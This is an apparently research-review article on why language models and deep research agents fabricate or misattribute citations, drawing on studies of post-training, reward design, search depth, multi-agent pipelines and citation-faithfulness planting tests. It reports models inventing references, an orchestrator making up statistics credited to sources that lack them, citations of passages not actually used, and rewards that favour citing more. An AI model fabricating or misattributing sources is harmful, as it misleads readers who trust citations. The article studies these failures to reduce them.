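|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

The first column supports the ignorance account, because fabrication rises as real sources become harder to produce. The second suggests that ignorance is not the only cause, because the rate nearly triples on known questions even though the request doesn't change what the model knows. A model that remembers only one relevant paper may invent a second if the prompt asks for two.

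To test whether a crude reward would favour this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features of citations: their number, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. The model had no information about whether a citation existed. It preferred the final OLMo model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so its preference depended almost entirely on the number of citations.

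A reward that counts citations would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. But half of the preference model's training answers came from post-trained models and half from base models, so that model may have learned only to recognise post-trained answers. The votes in *Search Arena* are better evidence of what people reward.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's main prediction was that if training rewards fabrication, post-training should increase it most on obscure questions, where a real source exists and the incentive to invent a citation is strongest. A model can't give a real citation for an unanswerable question, and it probably can't for an obscure one either. Naboulsi therefore reasoned that a model that fabricates only because it can't retrieve the source should behave similarly on both.

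The study didn't find that training increased fabrication more on obscure questions than on known ones. With twelve models, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication by an estimated 9% more on obscure questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% less to 21% more. That result alone would be weak evidence, because the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. With fifteen models, that chance was 83%, and the increase was if anything smaller on obscure questions, by an estimated 7%, with an interval from 14% smaller to 1% larger.

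That counts against the version of the incentive account that Naboulsi tested. The prediction itself is questionable, because a model that hasn't memorized a paper has no obvious way to distinguish an obscure paper from a nonexistent one. A general reward for citing might therefore increase fabrication on every kind of question, which is roughly what the study found. But the result doesn't give this looser version much support, since ordinary instruction-following predicts the same thing.

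Post-trained models are better at following instructions. If a user asks for two citations, such a model gives two, whether or not it knows two real ones. It can therefore fabricate citations even if training never rewarded it for fooling anyone. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the cause but not instruction-following, as Naboulsi acknowledges.

The timing of the rise also fits obedience or imitation at least as well. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the later stages. Most of the rise therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to copy example answers and its own answers are not scored. Preference training may have added to the rise, and the last stage added nothing measurable.

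The measurements are also imperfect. Naboulsi, the only author, labelled all the hand-checked citations alone. A language model with web search classified most of the others, and partway through it began to search less. The share of citations it classified with no recorded search effort rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. Its searching later recovered, but it still classified about 50% as fabricated.

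Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others. Comparisons between prompts gave mixed results, and the only warning sign involved the prompt that permitted uncertainty. In a hand-checked sample, 80% of the citations that the judge called fabricated were fabricated, so the large differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates. The results also depend on a separate correction for fabricated citations that the software had first accepted as real. Without it, the interaction falls from 47.8 points to 33.5, and the gap between the citation and long-answer prompts falls from 28 points to 12.6.

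### Admitting that there is no source

A model that doesn't know of a real source can still avoid fabricating one. Naboulsi's third prompt added a single sentence telling the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed. Fabrication fell on all three kinds of questions, including from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure ones and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones.

The models achieved this largely by citing less often. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, a figure that doesn't depend on the unreliable judge. The remaining citations also seem to have been better. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about half of the answers with citations contained a fabricated one when the models received only the question, compared with about a third when they had permission to be unsure.

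It is less clear how often the models' answers expressed doubt. Naboulsi reports an abstention rate near zero in one passage and 41% in another, where the figure seems to include every answer without citations. An answer that makes a claim without citing a source avoids a fabricated citation, but the reader still can't tell that the claim is a guess.

Commercial models also differ in how freely they cite. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini gave 3,149 real references and 406 that the software classed as fabricated. Given the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 2,949 real references and 3,885 classed as fabricated. GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter fewer real references than the older GPT-4o-mini, but almost 90% fewer fabricated ones. A check found that about a tenth of the references classed as fabricated were real, too few to change these comparisons. GPT-5-mini was evidently much better at leaving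 out references it would have got wrong.

None of the ten models gave formal citations when Naser asked the same questions without requesting references. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication and that it isn't intrinsic to the models. That goes too far, because a model that gives no references can't invent any. The models Naboulsi tested often cited sources even when the question didn't ask for them, probably because many of the questions were about particular papers or cases.

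For abstention to work well, a model needs some internal sign that a reference is doubtful. Some evidence suggests that small models have one. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier gave a fabricated citation a higher score than a real one 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal may be specific to citations. Rao and colleagues describe earlier work in which models named authors inconsistently for references they had invented but accurately for real ones. Developers could use such signals to make a model withhold doubtful references, although neither result means that a model knows it is inventing a source.

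### Changing the reward

Comparing models before and after post-training can't establish why they fabricate citations, because post-training changes many things at once. Naboulsi writes that establishing the cause would require an experiment that varies the reward used in training. Researchers could train several copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions. They could reward one copy for every citation, another only for citations that exist, and a third both for citations that exist and for stating when it can't provide a source. All the copies would start with the same tendency to follow instructions, so large differences in fabrication would suggest that the reward was the cause. Testing the copies again with a search engine would show how much of the effect remains when they have better tools.

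No study described here has done this for invented references, but one small experiment did change the reward. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite real papers from memory. Software looked up each reference in two scholarly catalogues, and the reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1u,$$

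where $N$ is the number of references and $u$ the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references got −1.

Goyal tested the model on 40 medical questions kept out of training, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training, then rose to 79.7% by the end. Goyal picked the best point using these same questions, so the true rate at that point is probably a little higher than 76.7%.

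The model improved while citing slightly more. The average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7, and the total number of verified references rose from 168 to 287. This is surprising, because an answer without references would have scored better than the average answer both before training and at the model's best. Goyal gave such answers a score of −1 to stop the model from citing nothing, but the average score was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. The model may have produced too few answers without references during training to learn from them.

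Better recall is only part of the explanation. The trained model also cited famous papers more often, probably because it had read more about them, and mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This helped on broad questions but hurt on narrow ones. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited better-known studies of the drug for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward counted these citations as valid because the studies exist, even though they don't answer the question.

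The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published paper, also fell from 54% to 14%. In Goyal's examples, the software rejected several references because the DOI led to a different paper. Some of those may have been real papers with a wrong DOI, in which case omitting the DOI would have raised the score even if the model's recall had not improved.

The project shows that rewarding real references can reduce fabrication somewhat. It doesn't show that earlier rewards caused the fabrication, because Goyal didn't train a second copy of the model with a reward for citations that no one checks.

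The citation rewards that Shao and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used can't settle the question either, because their models cited search results rather than sources from memory. The refusal experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the scoring argument, since they show that how developers score abstention can change how often a model guesses, but the researchers measured the model's answers and not whether it invented sources.

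For small models working from memory, ignorance still seems to be the larger obstacle. Goyal also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without any of the special training. It fabricated 68.5% of its references, a smaller share than the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated after training.

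## Whether more searching yields sources that support the claims

If models cite badly because they don't know the right sources, letting them read more should help. Advocates of retrieval expect an agent that runs fifty searches to find the page that states a fact directly, compare it with others and notice when its first source was wrong. Critics reply that a model with two hundred pages in its input has many more chances to cite the wrong page for a fact. Both could be right, because extra reading might improve a report while making its citations less reliable.

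Results like those in *LifeSearch* (2026) support the case for more searching. This benchmark rewards complete answers with traceable evidence, and among the 12 systems tested, those that took more steps tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and scored 37.1%. But these are different models, and a better model may both search more and write better answers. Isolating the effect of searching requires varying the amount of searching within one model.

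### From 2 tool calls to 150

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The table shows the share of citations that passed their check of whether the source supports the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
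| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic, so only support declined. Onweller and colleagues report an average decline of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's score fell by almost four fifths and Claude's by a little over a quarter.

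They attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model drawing on more passages is more likely to confuse them. They also argue that across their 14 models, the companies whose models cited most had the worst support. That comparison is weak because the three open models made far fewer tool calls than the commercial ones but had support scores of only 24%, 34% and 51%. The case for overload therefore depends mainly on the table above.

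Onweller and colleagues don't report how many reports or citations each row of the table covers. Some of the percentages could come from very small samples. Claude's 80.0% at two calls could be 4 citations out of 5, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. Claude's three scores at ten calls (links, relevance and support) fit a sample of 39 citations, and its next few rows fit samples of similar size. If the samples are that small, Claude's decline from 69% at 30 calls to 58% at 150 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too steep to be chance, unless a few unusual reports account for it.

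### Could the scoring produce the trend?

Two features of the scoring could have made citations look worse than they were.

The first is how much of the page the judge read. Onweller and colleagues mention the 5,000-character cut (roughly 800 words) only for the relevance check, but their pseudocode passes the same page content to the support check, so the cut may have applied there too. The opening of a page usually establishes its subject but often leaves out details needed to check a claim, such as a figure in a table halfway down. Since the judge rejected any claim whose facts were missing from the text, a cut would produce high relevance scores and low support scores, which is the pattern they found.

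Cutting source texts short before checking the citations could also produce the downward trend. With two tool calls, a model can retrieve little more than search results and perhaps one page, so it will tend to cite prominent facts. With 150, it can open long reports and cite details from deep inside them. Its citations could then fail more often because the cut removed the supporting passages, even if they were as good as before or better.

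The second feature is how the software matched citations to sentences. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Suppose a report on the invented town of Marrow Bay contains this passage:

> The council closed the beach in June 2019. It stayed shut for eleven weeks. Engineers later found a crack in the Harbour Street sewer (C).

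If source C is a newspaper article that mentions only the crack, the citation is correct where it stands, but the software counts one success and two failures. The rule is defensible, because writers often do use one citation for a whole passage. But it means that the score depends on how many uncited sentences a report contains. Let $r$ be the number of uncited sentences for each cited one, $s_c$ the share of cited sentences that pass and $s_u$ the share of uncited ones that pass. If each cited sentence has one citation, the score is

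$$\frac{s_c + r\,s_u}{1 + r}.$$

If $s_c$ stays at 80%, the score can fall just because $r$ rises. More searching may well raise $r$, since it changes the report as well as the evidence. For example, *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that longer searches tended to go with more in-text citations.

But this rule probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5.4's decline. Even if none of the uncited sentences passed, a fall from about 80% to 17% would require nearly four of them for every cited sentence. They would also have to be on the same subject as the cited page, because relevance was still 99% at 150 calls. Claude's decline would require only about four uncited sentences for every ten cited ones, which is much more plausible.

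A cut in the page text is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.4's decline, but it would have affected Claude too, so it works only if GPT-5.4 moved towards details deep inside long pages much more than Claude did. The decline also has an odd shape for an overload effect. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, when it can hardly have been overloaded, then only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 by 150. It scored 47.7% in the main experiment, higher than in any row of the table from ten calls upwards, which suggests that the choice of questions also matters a good deal.

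Onweller and colleagues could largely settle this by scoring the same reports again, giving the judge the whole page and applying each citation only to its own sentence. For now, their experiment is good evidence that extra searching doesn't by itself raise the share of supported citations, but the evidence that it drastically lowers that share comes from one model.

### More citations at the same accuracy

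An older benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gave more favourable results. It consists of 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model extracted each statement and the web address cited for it, merged duplicates, and judged whether the text of the page supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement and address pairs judged to be supported. Du and colleagues also measured the average number of supported citations per report.

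Three companies had both an ordinary search model and a deep research agent in the test, which took place in spring 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 88.4% | 4.8 |
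| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Google's agent gave more than three times as many supported citations as Google's search model, with almost the same accuracy. Perplexity's agent was more accurate than its search model, and OpenAI's was less accurate. The agents differ from the search models in more than how much they search, especially at OpenAI, where the agent used a different model. Still, all three agents should have been less accurate if more reading inevitably caused confusion. The most accurate systems were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary search, at about 94%. Du and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 could search in several rounds.

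A system can also be judged differently by the share of its citations that are supported than by the number. Based on OpenAI's figures, its agent gave about 52 citations per report, of which 11 or 12 were unsupported. GPT-4o with search gave between five and six, of which less than one was unsupported. The agent therefore gave about eight times as many supported citations and about eighteen times as many unsupported ones. It may be the better choice for someone who intends to check everything, but probably not for someone who will paste the report into a memo without checking it.

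### Why the figures differ

The scores of 78% and 94% are much higher than the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for commercial models a year later, but this doesn't mean that citations got worse. No model appears in both studies, and although Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, they took others from BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find. Du and colleagues also scored only statements that their extraction step had paired with an address, so an uncited sentence usually couldn't lower a system's score.

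Citation scores can fall sharply when uncited claims do count. *DREAM* (2026) gave an open research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a citation score of 4.78 out of 100, mainly because the agent rarely attached its claims to particular sources, which left readers little means of checking them. Yet the agent scored highest of the three tested on factuality and coverage.

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and its expert-written criteria cover 100 tasks. Each task has roughly 39 weighted criteria, about five of which concern citations to primary sources, such as a company's own filings. The citation score is the share of available points earned on those criteria, and the best system scored 64.6%. This is not the share of its citations that supported their claims, because a report can lose points for citing an accurate newspaper article instead of the filing, even if the article supports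 every word.

The tasks were also unusually hard, because Zhong and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, started from questions whose answers had dissatisfied Perplexity's users. Perplexity's own product ranked first with all three judges, but its overall score for the same reports was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first place is therefore more trustworthy than its scores.

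DRACO also provides some evidence on whether reading more improves citations. Claude Opus 4.5, with plain web search and a code-execution tool, took in about 669,000 tokens per task and scored 42.1% for citations. Perplexity's agent, running on the same model, took in about 769,000 and scored 62.5%. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 45.8% with only 45,000. These counts may include the same text several times, since agents often reread earlier results at each step, and providers may count differently. But a 15% difference in tokens can hardly explain a 20-point difference in scores between two systems with the same underlying model, so how the agent organises its searches and uses the results probably matters more.

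An agent may also make little use of what it reads later in a search. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), the DeepHalluBench study found that agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. If so, an agent may keep relying on a weak source it found early even after it finds a better one.

The kind of question also matters. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) broke answers into statements and compared each with its sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across search engines and research agents. The research modes were less overconfident and could cite their statements thoroughly, but remained very one-sided on debated questions. A support score can miss this, because every sentence in a one-sided answer may have a source that supports it. More searching won't help much if the system searches only for evidence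 on one side.

The failure rate in SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical references, depends on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. According to the summary of its published results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses from seven language models lacked full support from their sources, while about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search did. An early account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives the same 30% for GPT-4 with retrieval. The rate is higher for responses because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement has a 70% chance of support and the errors are independent, a response with five statements has full support only 17% of the time.

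Short answers leave less room for unsupported claims but still contain some. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on a study in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. This looks better than most results for long reports, but the questions were probably easier too. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and metrics.

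### Models released in late 2026

No one seems to have published measurements of how well models released in late 2026 support their claims in long reports, or to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of tool calls on those models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer current, and newer models may cope better with long inputs.

The closest evidence comes from a narrower task, describing earlier work on a research question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six AI systems on this task, including Astra, Luna and Sonnet. When given the papers, the systems described a paper as a near match for the question 38 times. Independent checkers rejected 26 of these claims, or 68%, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 38% to 100%. The papers were real and usually related to the question, but the systems overstated how much the papers had covered.

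Searching may have worsened Astra's tendency to conclude that a question had already been answered. Astra described 8% of questions taken from accepted papers as still open when it searched for itself, and 30% when the researchers gave it the papers it had found, without live search. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the difference seems to come from searching itself or from the form in which the results arrived.

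### Which agent makes the mistake

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three systems that led the DeepResearch Bench ranking of open-source systems in May 2026. In all three, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter agent that writes the chapters. Facts and citations can change whenever one agent passes its work to another.

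Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that this agent had received. A judge, GPT-5 mini, applied three tests in order:

- If the input doesn't fully support the sentence, the agent has hallucinated.
- If the input supports the sentence only with the help of uncited passages, the agent has relied on uncited material.
- If cited passages support the sentence but the agent has dropped citations it needs, the sentence is uncited or has insufficient citations.

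The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that contained any mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, one document at a time | 3.8% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, several documents together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
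| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

(In the first row, AI-Q's figure is for extracts copied from a page and the other two are for summaries.)

This is the best evidence for the critics' view that models mix up their sources. Agents that dealt with one document made few mistakes, but mistakes became common as soon as an agent had to combine several. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference comes from the models used. AI-Q uses a small model for its researcher and a frontier model for its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them.

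The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues traced each error back to the agent that introduced it. They attribute 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the system's orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

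These shares probably exaggerate the orchestrator's role, because the search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher makes up a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the sentence matches the orchestrator's input, so the method records a missing citation by the orchestrator and stops before finding that the researcher made up the fact.

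Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
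| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Ratings of report quality stayed about the same. The gains in recall are only a little larger than the standard errors, which are between 3 and 4 points, so they need a larger test. Neither change altered the amount of searching, so if the gains hold up, a developer can get better citations from the same searches by giving the writing model the original words.

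### Real evidence in the wrong place

A claim can fail a support check even when the system has already found evidence for it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looked for support beyond the citation next to each claim. A substantial share of claims had support in a different page cited in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of all claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. More searching wouldn't help with these claims, because the system already has the right page and needs to cite it.

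Numbers are particularly easy to misattribute. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that most of the errors in a labelled sample were real numbers attached to the wrong result. A simple check that looked for each number anywhere in the agents' records accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that annotators couldn't trace to the right result. Accidental matches become more likely as an agent collects more material.

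Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied systems that answer a question about one drug with clinical evidence about another. This error can mislead a doctor about a treatment, even though the documents are real and the system may report them accurately. It got past the faithfulness, hallucination and citation checks that Caruzzo and colleagues considered.

An ordinary reader would surely reject a claim that drug X reduces relapses if the cited trial tested drug Y. An automatic grader can miss this error if it checks the sentence "it reduced relapses by a third" without knowing which drug "it" refers to.

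Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models under conditions designed to provoke the error. At the most difficult settings, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87%, and models with extra medical training were among the worst. In a retrieval system already in use, the rate was lower, at 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs. It rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because fewer studies of them exist.

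Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing one drug's results to another, but made up answers instead. Searching further would help if a study of the right drug exists. If none does, it will mostly turn up studies of similar drugs, whose results the models can then attribute to the wrong drug. They therefore propose a separate check of whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. In their tests, it caught 98.7% of the wrong-drug answers, and 97% of its warnings were correct.

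## Whether a supporting source is the one the model used

Checking a citation can confirm that the cited trial tested the right drug and found what the answer claims, but not that the model got the finding from that trial. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from a citation.

Someone checking whether Marrow Bay closed its beach in June 2019 needs only a source that supports the claim, such as the council's notice. Careful writers also add citations for facts they already knew.

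Explaining why a model made a claim requires knowing which source it used. If a date is wrong, a developer has to find out whether it came from an inaccurate page, an accurate page that the model misread, or the model's weights, because each problem needs a different fix. Deciding who deserves credit also requires knowing which source the model used. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies pairs of retrieved documents that both support the same part of an answer. Citing either is correct, so the system's choice only determines which one gets credit.

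*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls attribution "corroborative" when it identifies a source that supports a statement and "contributive" when it identifies a source that caused the model to write it. For example, if a model misreads a passage, nothing supports the resulting sentence, so a corroborative method finds no source, but a contributive method should point to the misread passage.

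Even readers who only want the truth have some reason to care which source the model used, since they often trust an answer because of its source's reputation, without opening the link. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, go further and argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That is too strong, because if a model answers from memory and the first page it opens agrees, the page is independent evidence. The argument works better if the model gave a date, had five pages, three of which gave other dates, and cited the one that agreed. The citation would pass a support check, but the reader would not learn about the disagreement.

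### The planting test

The best-known evidence that models cite sources they didn't use comes from the published version of the paper that defined citation faithfulness, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. Their test starts from the idea that adding irrelevant text to the documents should not change a citation if the answer stays the same. It has four steps:

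1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and marks which words of the answer each citation covers.
2. The researchers copy some of the cited words to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for those words.

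The researchers used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage along with the original two.

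| Passage that received the copied words | Tests | Same words in the new answer | Doctored passage cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant to the question, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the highest of three rates and covers only the tests in which the new answer repeated the original words. They discarded the other tests because a citation for a different statement can't be compared with the original. As a share of all 702 tests, the figure is 39%.

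More importantly, the figure is the share of tests in which the model cited the doctored passage, not the share of unfaithful citations in its ordinary answers. Command R+ cites about three passages per statement, so it may add the doctored passage to its original citations, as in the Carl Weathers example, and those may still be faithful. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model could ignore every planted phrase, answer from memory and cite whichever passage is closest in meaning to its answer. The 57% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

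### Subtracting what happens without planting

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters.

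In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

They also added a control, because editing the documents might change citations even without the copied words. The rate they attribute to planting is

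$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}),$$

where the control is the same set of passages without the copied words.

In the main version of the test, the researchers plant the four words in a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite. The control rate is then zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage for the claim. When the researchers instead swapped in a passage from another question, without planted words, models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

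The control matters most when the passage already has a citation elsewhere in the answer and the scoring accepts a citation anywhere. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model cited such passages in all 69 cases without planting and in 58 (84%) after planting, so the 84% is not evidence that planting caused the citations. This problem affects Wallat and colleagues' 55% less because they looked for citations attached to the planted words.

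On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) moved to the doctored passage. The rates on three other datasets were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they label exploratory because they hadn't planned to calculate it. This figure is hard to reproduce, since their counts add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, and the plain average of the four rates is 10.2%.

These rates are far below 57%, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Khan and Bhuyan used a different model, allowed only one citation per sentence, and kept the cases in which the answer changed.

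### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested whether training a model to search and answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three open search agents that other researchers had trained from the same weights. All three agents were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none was rewarded for its citations. The table shows the share of citations that moved to the doctored passage.

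| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent improved detectably. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which on Natural Questions would mean halving the rate, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%. On RAGTruth, where the base model's rate was 2.9%, a 7-point improvement was impossible.

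The only statistically significant change was a worsening on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher than the base model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The difference was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan used random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in what the models found would not affect the comparison. However, the agents had been trained to search. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore applies to citing from fixed passages, and an agent that chooses its own sources might behave differently.

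The study also lacked a comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, one would expect a null result from a reward that ignores citations.

Khan and Bhuyan propose planting phrases during training and lowering the reward whenever the citation moves with the phrase. This would take little compute because it needs no judge model. Whether it would make citations more faithful depends on why the citation moves.

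### Why a citation might move

Planting puts part of the claim into the doctored passage. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and after planting it ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". Together these nearly state the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to use only the numbered passages. A model that cites the cartoon summary has chosen a much worse source than the passage about Ledger, but it may have found the claim in the summary instead of answering from memory and looking for a match. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check any of the moved citations by hand. If it is common, their proposed penalty would punish models for citing passages that contain the claim.

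Wallat and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the model only the doctored passage. The model repeated the original statement for 57 (21%) of the 273 relevant passages that had been cited, compared with 111 (41%) when it was given all the originally cited passages. They conclude that most of the doctored passages don't contain the claim. But the check is not very sensitive, because the model repeated the statement less than half the time even with the genuine sources. It also did so about half as often with the doctored passages as with the genuine ones, which is a high rate if the doctored passages lack the claim. Some of those answers probably came from memory, and a run without any passages would have shown how many.

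Another clue is whether the model cites relevant passages more often than random ones, as it should if it reads them. "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about *Rocky* suggests that he was in the film, but it suggests nothing after a speech by Nixon. Command R+ did cite relevant passages more often (57% against 12%), but it begins by predicting which documents are relevant, so it may have ruled out the random ones at that step. Qwen2.5-7B showed a much smaller gap on Natural Questions (14.0% against 10.8%), which looks more like word matching.

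van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for an explanation inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a sentence that answers the question and once with an irrelevant sentence. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the model more or less likely to cite.

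The question was worded identically in both runs, but swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. This suggests that the model cites largely because the document mentions the subject of the question, and that the citing process runs alongside answering. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on answer accuracy.

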